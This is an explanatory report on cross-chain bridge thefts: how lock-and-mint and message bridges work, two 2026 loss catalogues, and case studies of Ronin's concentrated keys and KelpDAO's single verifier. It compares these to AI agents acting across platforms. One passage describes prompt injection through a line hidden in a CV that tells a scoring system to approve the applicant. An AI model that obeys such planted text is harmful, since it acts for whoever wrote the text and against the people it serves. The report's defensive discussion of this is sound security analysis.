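# Cross-chain bridge failures and what they show about AI agents that move money or authority between platforms

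## What does a cross-chain bridge do, and what has to be trusted?

A cross-chain bridge releases or creates assets on one blockchain based on evidence of what happened on another. People use bridges to move money to a blockchain with lower fees, or to an application that runs on only one blockchain. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (Azad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic at more than $24 billion a month. Thieves have taken billions of dollars from bridges. Much of a bridge's security depends on who reports events on the other blockchain and who checks those reports. AI agents are language models run in a loop with tools that let them take actions as well as write text. They raise a similar problem when they spend money or use someone's authority on a platform their operator does not control.

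### Ledgers, contracts and keys

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers (nodes) keep in matching copies. The nodes collect transactions into blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so changes to old entries can be detected. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, describes such ledgers as tamper-evident and tamper-resistant. No central office holds a master copy, so the nodes, which are run by strangers, follow a set of rules called a consensus mechanism to agree on the next block. A very recent block can still drop out of the agreed history. Finality is the point after which nobody can reverse a transaction in practice.

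Each blockchain has its own coin, such as ether on Ethereum, which pays the transaction fees. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. NIST's glossary entry *Smart contract* specifies that every node runs the program and that all of them must derive the same result, which is the condition that matters most for bridges. A contract can hold assets and pay them out under its own rules, without a person approving the payment. It can also issue tokens, which are balances in a record that the contract keeps.

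People control their accounts with private keys, which are secret numbers that wallet software uses to sign transactions. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the private key signed a transaction, but this doesn't show who was using the key or what they thought they were signing. NIST counts keys and signing procedures among the most valuable targets for attackers, partly because transactions are so hard to reverse.

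Anyone who steals the key to a single-key account can take its funds. A multi-signature account, or multisig, needs several keys to approve a transaction, and the number it needs is the threshold. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) cites Ronin, a bridge built for the game Axie Infinity, whose contract released funds on five valid signatures out of nine. A thief with four keys could not take the funds, and the bridge could keep working with four signers offline, but both protections depended on the keys being held separately.

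### Why one chain cannot check another

Smart contracts can't fetch data from outside the blockchain themselves, because every node must reach the same result when running them. *Oracles*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, explains that nodes only answer true-or-false questions using data already on the chain, such as whether the right key signed or whether an account has enough funds. If a contract instead requested the current price of ether from a website, nodes running the same code a moment apart would get different answers because the price constantly changes, and they could no longer agree on the state of the ledger.

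The usual remedy is an oracle, a service that fetches outside data and writes it onto the chain in an ordinary transaction. All the nodes then read the same stored figure, so they agree, but the figure may still be wrong. Contracts that were supposed to remove the need for trust therefore depend on whoever supplies the data, which the Ethereum documentation calls the oracle problem.

A contract on one blockchain cannot directly read another, just as it cannot directly read other outside data. For example, a contract on chain B cannot check whether somebody deposited 100 coins on chain A, because chain B's nodes do not hold chain A's ledger and follow different consensus rules. A person can compare the two public ledgers online, but somebody has to report the deposit to the contract that controls the money, and its programmers have to decide in advance what form of evidence it will accept.

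### One transfer in numbers

Lock-and-mint is the easiest design to follow. The bridge holds an asset in escrow on one chain and issues a matching token, called a wrapped token, on another. The wrapped token has value only while its backing, the coins in escrow, is there to redeem it. Suppose Alice starts with 100 coins on chain A, moves all of them to chain B, and later brings 40 back. Ignoring fees, the balances are as follows.

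| Step | Alice's coins on A | Coins in escrow on A | Wrapped tokens on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice sends 100 coins to the bridge contract on A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The contract on B mints 100 wrapped tokens for Alice | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Alice burns (destroys) 40 wrapped tokens on B | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| The contract on A releases 40 coins to Alice | 40 | 60 | 60 |

In every row, the number of wrapped tokens in circulation, W, must not exceed the number of coins in escrow, E (W ≤ E). The two are equal when nothing is in transit. E is larger between the lock and the mint, and again between the burn and the release, which is harmless. The rule holds because the bridge locks coins before it mints tokens and burns tokens before it releases coins. If it minted first and collected the coins later, there would be tokens in circulation with nothing behind them. The same would happen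 if it minted against a deposit that had not reached finality and the deposit then dropped out of chain A's history.

Azad and colleagues set out a stricter version as three properties. The peg requires that one wrapped token always exchange for one original. Consistency requires that locked coins stay out of reach until someone burns or locks the corresponding tokens. Causality requires that each transaction on the destination chain correspond to exactly one earlier transaction on the source chain, and the reverse. Requiring exactly one match rules out a second mint against the same deposit. The reverse direction also protects users from a loss that the inequality allows. If a bridge took Alice's 100 coins and never minted anything, she would lose them, but W ≤ E would still hold.

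Neither contract can test the backing rule by itself. The contract on chain A records E and the contract on chain B records W, and no program on either chain can compare the two without a report from outside. A false message can therefore break the rule while both contracts run without an error. If, after the last row of the table, someone obtained 60 wrapped tokens without a deposit, there would be 120 tokens backed by only 60 coins. The false tokens would be indistinguishable from Alice's, so whoever redeemed first would be paid in full, and the remaining holders would have claims on an empty escrow.

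### Other kinds of bridge

Burn-and-mint bridges need no escrow. The bridge destroys the asset on the first chain and creates the same asset on the second, which works when the asset's issuer controls its supply on both. Circle, the company that issues the dollar-linked token USDC, runs a bridge of this kind. Circle's *Message passing* describes how a contract on the source chain emits a message, Circle's off-chain service signs it, and a contract on the destination chain receives the signed message and passes its contents on for minting. Circle's *CCTP FAQ* criticises lock-and-mint bridges for adding trust assumptions, and a burn-and-mint bridge does avoid holding escrowed coins that could be stolen. The signing service is still a single point of failure, since a false signature could create tokens from nothing, although USDC holders already depend on Circle.

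Circle's message is a good guide to what any bridge message has to specify. It names the source and destination chains, the sender, the recipient and the amount. It includes a nonce, an identifier that the destination chain accepts only once, to guard against replay, the reuse of a genuine message. It also includes an expiry, set 24 hours ahead, and the minimum level of finality that the source transaction must reach before Circle's service will sign. Tying an authorization to its exact purpose in this way is called binding. If any one of these fields were missing, a genuine signature could cover something its signer never meant to approve.

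In a liquidity-pool bridge, liquidity providers keep reserves on both chains and, for a fee, pay the user from the reserve on the destination chain, without creating new tokens. Azad and colleagues name Connext and Across as examples and attribute the appeal of these bridges to speed. Some bridges that rely on Ethereum to settle disputes make users wait seven days to withdraw, whereas a liquidity provider can pay at once. The provider carries the risk in the meantime and needs good reason to believe that the user's deposit is real.

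General-message bridges carry arbitrary data and instructions as well as assets. *Bridges*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, lists Axelar, LayerZero and Nomad in this group. The rule for these bridges is broader than the backing rule. A contract on the destination chain should act only on an authenticated message about a valid event on the source chain. The possible damage is also broader, because it depends on what the receiving contract can do. Of all these designs, this one most resembles an AI agent taking instructions from another platform.

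### Five functions and what each has to get right

In *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges*, Samiha, Rahman and Mukta (2026) studied 48 real attacks and sorted the parts of a bridge into five functions: deposit, relay, verification, execution, and governance and operations. The first four follow the path of a transfer, although some designs merge or reorder them, and the fifth oversees the other four.

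In the deposit stage, the contract on chain A takes Alice's 100 coins, updates its records and emits an event, a log entry giving the sender, recipient, amount and destination. Every later stage relies on the log entry rather than the coins, so the contract must emit one only if the coins have arrived. Typical causes of failure are faulty locking logic and missing input checks.

A relayer works off-chain. It watches chain A for events, waits for finality, and turns the details into a proof or a signed message for chain B. It has to pick out the right event from the right contract and copy it correctly. If it reads chain A through an outside data service, the bridge depends on that service too. The harm a bad relayer can do depends heavily on the design. If chain B checks independent proof, it rejects altered messages, so the relayer can only delay or withhold messages. But a relayer whose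 own signature serves as the proof can make chain B pay out on a false message.

Verification means deciding, on chain B, whether the evidence is good enough. The parties and programs that make this decision are the bridge's verifiers. Samiha and colleagues describe three common methods. The contract can require signatures from a minimum number of validators. It can check chain A's block headers together with a Merkle proof, a short series of fingerprints showing that a transaction belongs to a particular block. Or it can check a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation produced the stated result without the contract having to repeat it. With signatures, the contract checks only that enough keys signed, not the deposit itself. *Bridges* says that relying on outside signers makes a bridge fast and easy to connect to many chains, but less secure. Proof-based bridges without trusted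 signers depend instead on the code that checks the proofs, which can have errors.

Once the message is approved, the contract on chain B executes it by minting the 100 wrapped tokens, releasing locked assets, or calling another contract. It has to pay the right amount to the right recipient, and only once. If it fails to record which messages it has already honoured, it will accept the same genuine message again. Errors in how it tracks balances can do similar damage, even when the deposit was real and the verification was sound.

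Governance and operations covers everything that can change the other four: the keys that upgrade contracts, the list of validators, the power to pause the bridge, and the websites, cloud servers and build systems around it. Its task is to keep those powers with the people entitled to them. Ahmadvand and colleagues give two contrasting examples. If one account holds the upgrade key, whoever controls that account can empty the bridge within seconds. If upgrades instead need most of the keys in a multisig, followed by a 48-hour timelock (a compulsory delay before a change takes effect), defenders have two days to respond. A user looking only at the transfer path would see no difference between the two bridges.

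Samiha and colleagues classify each attack by the function where trust first broke, which is often not the one that released the money. If a thief steals signing keys, the verification contract accepts the signatures and the execution contract pays. Both contracts worked as written, so they classify the attack as a failure of governance and operations. Some real bridges don't separate the five functions this neatly. One company may run the relayer, hold the signing keys and control upgrades, and a single break-in there would affect several functions at once.

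### AI agents and the platforms they run on

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans a step, acts, observes the result, and repeats. "Plans" here means producing the kind of output a person would produce when planning, and implies nothing about understanding or intent. A language model generates the output, and surrounding software, called the harness, turns it into actions and feeds the results back. The actions go through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service.

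AI agents use secret keys or tokens to prove their identity to services and to one another. Thieves can steal these credentials when operators leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance uses invented scenarios, not documented incidents, but its point about credentials also applies to bridge signatures, because anyone who holds the key passes the check.

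An agent's deployment environment is the platform, operator, accounts and rules under which it runs. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much governance the interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation runs all the agents and can set every rule. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under an agreed framework, backed by a mediating party or a contract. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority, and trust between the parties behind them is "verified or absent". The comparison with bridges applies to the last two, which were still uncommon when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026. Most organisations used agents internally or gave customer-facing ones a narrow job. Few had deliberately connected agents to each other, though consumers' own agents had begun to use company services. There is therefore little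 evidence from real deployments across platforms.

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness with no close counterpart in a bridge contract, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C argues that developers may therefore never eliminate the problem completely and should limit what an agent can do, for instance by cutting its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt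 injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports more recent research that supports this advice, in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

A supplier's agent on one platform might tell a company's purchasing agent on another that a manager has approved an invoice. If the message is signed, the purchasing agent's software can confirm which key signed it. But the agent may have no way to read the records that show whether the manager really approved, whether the approval covers this invoice and this amount, and whether somebody has already paid it. Payment protocols for agents try to supply some of that proof. The contract on chain B is in much the same position with Alice's 100 coins, and bridge designers have had several years of expensive failures to learn which substitutes for direct knowledge are reliable. How far will agents that act on claims from other platforms fail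 in the same ways?

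## How much have bridges lost, and to which kinds of failure?

Two catalogues of bridge thefts came out in November 2026, and their totals differ by almost $850 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues list 72 incidents from June 2021 to July 2026, with $3.52 billion in reported losses. Samiha and colleagues list 48 incidents from January 2022 to August 2026, with $2.676 billion. The catalogues include most of the same large thefts but classify them by different rules.

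### How the two teams built their lists

Ahmadvand and colleagues used AI agents to gather reports from hack databases and security firms, and to search again for missed incidents. A second pass compared each amount and cause with the original sources, and the researchers then verified every entry. Their catalogue includes any incident in which attackers took funds through a bridge, including through its website. The researchers work for the Monad Foundation, which is tied to the Monad blockchain, and they used the catalogue to build a scoring system for bridges that serve Monad. They therefore have some interest in finding that code audits miss the main danger. They publish the full list, so others can recalculate the totals.

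Samiha and colleagues, who are university researchers, searched academic databases, security firms' reports, official post-mortems and on-chain records. They found 60 candidate incidents, then dropped five outside their period and seven outside their scope, such as attacks on exchanges. Official post-mortems backed by an independent technical source support 21 of the remaining 48 incidents, two or more independent sources support another 23, and an official report alone supports three. Nobody has published a cause for the last incident, TeleSwap, so the researchers inferred one from blockchain activity.

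Earlier surveys, which Samiha and colleagues summarise, mostly sorted attacks by technical vulnerability. XScope, a 2022 detection tool, used three classes of vulnerability, and a 2024 survey listed 12 attack vectors. Another project compared 64 bridge designs and 31 thefts. These earlier studies are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the many incidents of 2026.

### Why the totals differ

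Most of the gap comes from 2021, which only Ahmadvand and colleagues cover. They list eight incidents that year, worth $645 million, of which the Poly Network theft accounts for $611 million. From 2022 onwards, their total is about $2.88 billion and Samiha and colleagues' is about $2.68 billion. The $200 million difference matches the loss at Mixin Network, which Samiha and colleagues leave out, but larger disagreements also happen to cancel out. Ahmadvand and colleagues value the Ronin theft at $540 million and the EvoDeFi loss at $66 million, while Samiha and colleagues put them at $625 million and $0.32 million. A $47.5 million loss at Messina appears only in the shorter list.

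The teams also differ on whether to count prevented attacks. Ahmadvand and colleagues include seven cases where someone found a flaw or stopped an attack before any money left. They enter each at $0, which raises the number of incidents but not the total losses. Samiha and colleagues count only incidents with an actual loss.

Both teams report gross losses, without subtracting money that victims later recovered. Net losses can be much lower. Molly White's *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets* describes a theft from a cross-chain swap service in which the attacker returned everything, so the gross loss was $3.8 million and the net loss was zero.

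Unbacked tokens are harder to value, because an attacker can mint far more than anyone will buy. SlowMist, a blockchain security firm that keeps a public list of thefts, records a 2026 attack on the Symbiosis bridge in which the attacker minted about 46.1 billion unbacked tokens, each nominally worth one bitcoin. The attacker sold some of them for about $336,000, and SlowMist puts the loss at $775,000. Samiha and colleagues note what the dollar figure measures for each incident, and they use the lowest value when sources give a range.

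### What failed

Ahmadvand and colleagues sort incidents by whether the bridge's code did what its programmers intended. They record a code bug if it did not. If the code worked as intended but the attacker got past weak keys, thresholds, data feeds or controls, they record a configuration failure, which they call a failure of "security posture". Wormhole had a code bug, because its signing keys stayed safe but a flaw in the signature check let an attacker mint funds without valid signatures. Ronin was a configuration failure, because the contract worked correctly but the attacker held enough keys.

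They find 29 configuration failures, which fall into four kinds:

| Kind of configuration failure | Incidents | Losses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers obtained enough signing keys to approve a release | 11 | 1,095.0 |
| Attackers got signers to accept a false event | 7 | 317.6 |
| Somebody stole or misused an administrator's key | 10 | 175.7 |
| Attackers hijacked the bridge's website | 1 | 0.2 |

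Over the whole period, code bugs were more common than configuration failures, with 43 incidents, and caused larger losses, at $1.93 billion against $1.59 billion. Code bugs caused about 71% of losses in 2021 and 2022, but configuration failures caused 88% from 2023 onwards. Code bugs were still more frequent in those later years, with 25 incidents to 20.

All 20 configuration failures since 2023 were of kinds that had already occurred by 2022. This supports the paper's criticism that operators have not learned from earlier thefts, although the kinds are broad. "Attackers obtained enough signing keys" covers phishing, a break-in at a cloud provider and a dishonest insider, so a theft could use a new method and still count as a repeat.

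Samiha and colleagues instead assign each incident to one of six patterns, based on which of the bridge's trust assumptions the attacker broke.

| Pattern | What the attacker does | Incidents | Losses ($ million) | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof forgery | Gets a verifier to accept forged or invalid evidence | 13 | 1,233.4 | 46.1% |
| Credential seizure | Obtains genuine keys and uses them without permission | 13 | 1,072.3 | 40.1% |
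| Logic exploitation | Uses a coding flaw outside verification | 9 | 270.4 | 10.1% |
| Event injection | Gets a genuine signal accepted for a deposit or burn that never happened or had no funds behind it | 7 | 90.5 | 3.4% |
| Economic-state manipulation | Distorts a price, balance or stake that the bridge relies on | 3 | 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Infrastructure hijacking | Takes over websites, hosting or build systems | 3 | 4.3 | 0.2% |

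Forged proofs and stolen credentials together account for 86.2% of losses. When incidents are grouped by which of the five bridge functions failed, failures in verification and in governance and operations account for 93.9% of losses and 31 of the 48 incidents. Deposit and relay failures account for 3.4%of losses.

Whether forged proofs or stolen credentials account for more of the losses depends on how one values unbacked tokens. When Samiha and colleagues left out the three major incidents whose loss figures rest on that valuation, the share for forged proofs fell from 46.1% to 3.3%, and the share for stolen credentials rose to 71.9%. The claim that the two together account for most of the losses is therefore safer than a ranking of one above the other.

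The 86.2% and 88% figures also measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. Forged proofs can result from a bug in the code that checks them, as at Wormhole, or from a weak set-up around working code.

### A few thefts decide the totals

The ten largest incidents make up 92.4% of the losses that Samiha and colleagues record, and Ronin alone makes up 23.4%. The other 38 incidents cost about $200 million in total. The median loss was $4.25 million, and the mean was $55.7 million. The Gini coefficient they report is 0.83, on a scale where 0 means every incident cost the same and a value near 1 means one incident caused nearly all the losses. In the longer list, ten thefts make up about 86% of losses, and the median is just over $4 million.

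Losses are also concentrated in a few thefts across crypto as a whole. InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on figures from the security firm PeckShield, attributes 92.3% of losses in 2026 up to the end of October to the ten largest crypto thefts. The largest by far, at about $6.3 billion, was from the exchange Binance.

With losses this uneven, a yearly total mostly records whether a very large theft happened that year.

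| Year | Ahmadvand and colleagues: incidents | Losses ($ million) | Samiha and colleagues: incidents | Losses ($ million) | Median loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from June) | 8 | 645 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| 2022 | 19 | 1,901 | 10 | 1,895 | 90.0 |
| 2023 | 7 | 500 | 3 | 213 | 86.8 |
| 2024 | 9 | 48 | 8 | 116 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 7 | 27 | 8 | 24 | 2.7 |
| 2026 (to July or August) | 22 | 401 | 19 | 427 | 4.3 |

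Losses appear to have fallen for three years and then risen about fifteenfold or more in 2026. A single theft from KelpDAO's bridge in April accounted for $292 million of the 2026 losses. Without it, the 2026 totals would be about $109 million and $135 million, still well above 2025 but far below 2022.

Yearly totals can also depend on how a theft is dated. Ahmadvand and colleagues date an $82 million theft from Orbit Bridge to 31 December 2023. It cannot be one of the three incidents that Samiha and colleagues list for 2023, because the losses from those three are already accounted for. It probably explains much of their higher figure for 2024.

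The median is less sensitive to one huge theft, and it suggests that the typical loss has shrunk since 2022, though by how much is uncertain. The $90 million median for 2022 comes from only ten incidents. Ahmadvand and colleagues list 15 incidents with losses that year, including several small ones, and the median of those 15 is $21 million. Both lists give a median of about $4 million for 2026, so the decline is much steeper in the list with fewer small thefts from the early years.

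### KelpDAO and the problem of labels

KelpDAO's bridge needed only one verifier to approve a message, and the attacker fed that verifier false data about the source chain. Ahmadvand and colleagues call this a configuration failure, because the contracts worked as written and the weakness was relying on one verifier with a vulnerable data feed. For off-chain software, they count a bug in signing software as a code failure but a relayer accepting a forged event as a configuration failure, because choosing which events to accept is part of the set-up.

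Samiha and colleagues considered classifying the $292 million attack as infrastructure hijacking because the attacker had compromised a system outside the blockchain. They chose proof forgery because that system did the verification. Either label is defensible, but choosing infrastructure hijacking would have raised that pattern's share of losses from 0.2% to about 11% and lowered the combined share of forged proofs and stolen credentials from 86.2% to 75.3%.

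Six incidents had a plausible second label, which gives 64 possible combinations of labels. Forged proofs and stolen credentials were the two most frequent patterns in every combination, and together they accounted for between 75.3% and 93.5% of losses, depending on the combination.

Ahmadvand and colleagues ran their own sensitivity tests on the 88% figure, and configuration failures caused most of the losses since 2023 in every test. Excluding KelpDAO lowers the figure to 82%. Counting failures of off-chain software as code failures, as earlier surveys did, lowers it to 87%. After subtracting recovered funds, configuration failures account for 75% of the losses.

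The choice of starting year matters more than any of these tests. In 2023, five configuration failures cost about $499 million, nearly all of that year's losses. From January 2024 onward, excluding KelpDAO, configuration failures account for about $64 million of $184 million in losses, or 35%. Two 2026 thefts, at THORChain and Gravity Bridge, are labeled key compromises in the detailed list but counted as code bugs in the summary. Counting both as key compromises would raise the share to 44%. Configuration failures caused the largest recent thefts, but the evidence that they also account for most of the losses from smaller ones is weak.

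### What the counts cannot show

Neither catalogue can show how likely a bridge is to be attacked. That would require knowing how many bridges were operating each year and, ideally, how much money each one held. Samiha and colleagues recorded more incidents in the first eight months of 2026 than in any earlier full year, but they do not conclude that attacks became more frequent, since there may have been more bridges to attack. The catalogues also can't show whether bridges with a single verifier fail more often than bridges with several, because they omit comparable bridges that did not fail.

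Unreported thefts are missing too, and small ones are the most likely to go unnoticed. Counts of public incidents also vary by source. In May 2026, Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue as Verus exploit brings 2026 total* (2026) reported eight bridge hacks so far that year and, citing PeckShield, losses of almost $329 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues list 11 incidents up to the Verus exploit, with about $336 million lost. The totals are close because both include KelpDAO, even though the incident counts differ by more than a third.

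The labels also depend on the judgement of the people who made the categories. In the shorter catalogue, one author classified each incident and another checked the result, so the team reports no measure of independent agreement. Both teams drew their categories from the same incidents they then sorted, and neither has tested them on new incidents.

### The rest of 2026

Thefts continued after both lists closed. SlowMist records 14 more bridge thefts, totalling about $11.6 million, between late July and 10 November that do not appear in the longer catalogue. These figures exclude two other SlowMist entries, a phishing site and a fake network set up to collect deposits.

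Three larger or similar-sized losses followed in November. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* notes that blockchain researchers first estimated the loss at around $4.9 million, before the company disclosed the higher figure. White's *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million* reports a loss of about that amount from a gaming project's bridge, and White's *Cyber bridge exploited for almost $1 million* puts a third theft at about $990,000. Added to the 22 incidents that Ahmadvand and colleagues list for January to July, these bring the 2026 total to at least 39 incidents and roughly $428 million. The sum is approximate because the sources define bridges differently.

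The loss figures depend on whether one disputed case counts as a bridge failure. InternetUA reports that in September attackers took 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid Network through a software fault. Liquid issues tokens against bitcoin that its operators hold, which resembles lock-and-mint, but SlowMist does not list the theft among its bridge events. Including it would raise the year's losses to almost $750 million and, if the fault counts as a code bug, lower the share of losses since 2023 due to configuration failures from 88% to about 66%. The attackers later returned $285 million, so the effect on net losses would be much smaller.

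## What happens when the trusted signers are compromised or not independent?

Bridges set signing thresholds so that no single theft or mistake can release the funds. Attackers have repeatedly obtained enough signatures anyway. These attacks are the most costly kind of configuration failure in the catalogue by Ahmadvand and colleagues.

A signature threshold protects a bridge only to the extent that the signers fail separately. The published accounts point to three faults that can make them fail together: one party may hold several of the keys, a permission granted for a temporary purpose may stay in force and let one party use another's key, or verifiers with separate keys may all get their information from the same source.

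### Nine keys, five needed

Suppose a bridge requires five of its nine keys, and an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining any given key during some period. If the keys fail independently, the chance of obtaining one particular set of five and no others is 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 2.5 in 10 million. There are 126 ways to choose five keys from nine, so the chance of obtaining exactly five is about 3.2 in 100,000. Including the chances of obtaining six or more, the chance of obtaining at least five is about 3.3 in 100,000.

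Now suppose one company keeps four of the keys on the same systems, so that a break-in yields all four or none. The attacker has a 5% chance of breaking in and then needs only one of the other five keys. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, so the chance of a theft is about 0.05 × 0.226, or 1.1 in 100. (The attacker could also fail to break into the company and steal all five of the other keys, but this adds only about 3 in 10 million.) A theft is now about 340 times more likely, even though the bridge still needs five of its nine keys and no single key is easier to steal.

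If the company can also obtain a fifth signature from someone else, one break-in is enough, and the chance of a theft rises to 5 in 100, the same as for a bridge with a single key. The table also shows a higher threshold for comparison.

| How the nine keys fail | Chance of theft, five needed | Chance of theft, eight needed |
|---|---|---|
| All separately | 3.3 in 100,000 | 3.4 in 10 billion |
| Four together, five separately | 1.1 in 100 | 1.5 in 1 million |
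| Five together, four separately | 5 in 100 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold helps in every row, but a bridge that needs eight of nine signers stops working when two are offline. And if five keys are compromised together, a threshold of eight gives only about as much protection as a threshold of five was meant to give.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, and real keys rarely fall into such neat groups. Partly linked keys would usually give a result between the rows. The arithmetic applies to any group of approvers, including AI models that check each other's work and may make the same errors.

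A bridge contract can't do this calculation itself, because it has nine public keys but no information about who controls them. Ahmadvand and colleagues warn that an operator may claim its signers are independent when they are not. Their scoring system gives a bridge the lowest possible score if the evidence shows that one party controls too many of its signers or can replace the verifiers without delay. In 21 of the 29 configuration failures they studied, data on the blockchain already showed the weakness before the attack. In the other eight, the evidence was off-chain and would have been harder for outsiders to find.

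### Concentrated keys at Ronin and Multichain

Sky Mavis, the company that makes Axie Infinity, ran four of Ronin's nine validators. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice of the theft, explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five signatures because some nodes fell behind the chain or got stuck while synchronising, and a low threshold let withdrawals continue without them. An attacker who took over Sky Mavis's four validators therefore needed only one more signature to approve a withdrawal.

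According to Ronin's full post-mortem, *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis employees were facing constant phishing on social media, and the attacker compromised one of them. The attacker used that employee's access to get into the company's IT systems and reach the validators, and so obtained all four keys together, as in the second row of the table. The FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

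Control was even more concentrated at Multichain, whose 2023 loss Ahmadvand and colleagues also count as a configuration failure. One party controlled the bridge's whole signing system and could move the funds alone. When one party controls every key, the chance of a theft is the chance that this party is compromised, whatever the signing threshold. No other signer can refuse a transfer if that party is dishonest or acts under pressure.

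### A permission that outlived its purpose

The attacker at Ronin still needed a fifth signature, which came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran one of the other validators. In November 2021 the network had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help in distributing free transactions. The DAO delegated some of its authority to Sky Mavis by putting it on an allowlist, which let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. Sky Mavis stopped using the arrangement in December 2021, but nobody removed the company from the list. In March 2022 the attacker used Sky Mavis's server for free transactions to obtain the DAO's signature.

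Ronin's post-mortem counts the DAO's private key among five that the attacker controlled, but also reports that the attacker obtained the DAO's signature through the server. The contract would accept the signature either way. If the second description is accurate, the DAO's key may never have left its owner's machine. Storing the key more securely would then not have helped, but removing one entry from the allowlist would have left the attacker one signature short.

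On 23 March 2022 the attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC in two withdrawals, which Fortune (2022) valued at around $622 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows and found out six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. In the meantime, people kept holding and using tokens on Ronin that had lost most of their backing.

Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine validators and replaced its own four. By the time of the post-mortem, it had increased the total to 11 and planned to reach 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. It also required human approval for withdrawals as large as the stolen ones, commissioned new audits, and promised to reimburse users from a $150 million funding round and its own assets.

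In an update on 31 March, the company called the small number of validators the root cause. That explanation is incomplete because more validators make a theft harder only if different parties run them on separate systems, and a larger set would not have cancelled the DAO's old permission. Of the company's promises, the one in the headline of The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) comes closest to addressing that permission. Zero trust means checking every connection each time, on the assumption that threats may come from inside as well as outside. Applying it to partners' permissions as well as staff would have given the company a reason to review the allowlist.

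### KelpDAO's single verifier and its false data

The theft from KelpDAO's bridge on 18 April 2026 involved no stolen signing keys. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that stands for ether its users have deposited to earn a return. It moved rsETH between blockchains using LayerZero, a messaging system that lets each application choose its own verifiers. An application can require several verifiers to approve each message, but KelpDAO's bridge required only one, which was run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the system.

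Ahmadvand and colleagues note that auditors had repeatedly reviewed the underlying contracts. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) says the contract that paid out did "exactly what it was designed to do". It confirmed that the required verifier had approved the message.

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), which the company prepared with the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, traces the failure to the verifier's data. The verifier read the source chain through RPC nodes, which are servers that provide blockchain data. On 6 March an attacker tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious software, then used the developer's login sessions to get into the company's cloud systems. Over the following weeks the attacker altered two of LayerZero's own nodes to send the verifier false data.

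The verifier also drew on nodes run by an outside provider, so the false answers alone were not enough. On 18 April the attacker flooded that provider with traffic until it stopped responding. LayerZero's software switched to the two altered nodes, which reported a transfer that never happened, and the verifier signed a message confirming it. About an hour after the flooding began, the contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The attacker then used much of the rsETH as collateral on lending markets, which spread the losses further.

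The verifier was a committee of servers that each signed separately, but they all read the source chain through the same nodes, so the extra signatures gave no protection against the false data. The verifier's finality check did not help either, because the nodes could report an invented transaction as final. LayerZero concludes that its keys and contracts were not compromised, but that the single-verifier setting and the protection of the data feed failed.

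The outside provider and LayerZero's nodes were backups for each other, but the provider did not serve as a check on the nodes. LayerZero's verifier now requires agreement among several independent sources spread across different companies, hosting services and regions. Under this rule, an attacker who knocks sources offline can probably stop the bridge but can't make it rely on the remaining nodes. Ahmadvand and colleagues apply a similar test, giving the lowest score to bridges whose signers depend on a single data provider or keep going when a check fails.

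LayerZero's monitoring missed the attack because the altered nodes gave correct answers to the monitoring tools and false ones only to the verifier. Comparing the two sets of answers would have exposed the difference, and the company says it is building a check that does this. According to Kelp, the verifier signed two more forged transactions, together worth over $100 million, before Kelp paused its contracts.

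A second verifier would have stopped the theft only if the attacker could not also deceive it. If two verifiers each have an independent 5% chance of accepting false data, the chance that both do is 0.25%, but it stays at 5% if both read from the same nodes. LayerZero claims that a second verifier would have forced the attacker to carry out several attacks at once, which assumes that the verifiers use separate data sources.

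Kelp has questioned how independent the available verifiers were, alleging that LayerZero's verifier and one run by the company Nethermind shared many administrator accounts. CoinDesk reported the allegation in *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed* (2026) but did not verify it. Even if the allegation is true, the overlap may matter less than it seems. According to LayerZero's report, administrators of its standard verifier contract deliver messages that the signers have already signed. They can delay these messages or take the fees, but they cannot forge approvals or change the list of signers. In a case like KelpDAO's, it matters more whether the two verifiers got their data from the same place, which a list of administrators does not show.

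### Who was responsible for the setting?

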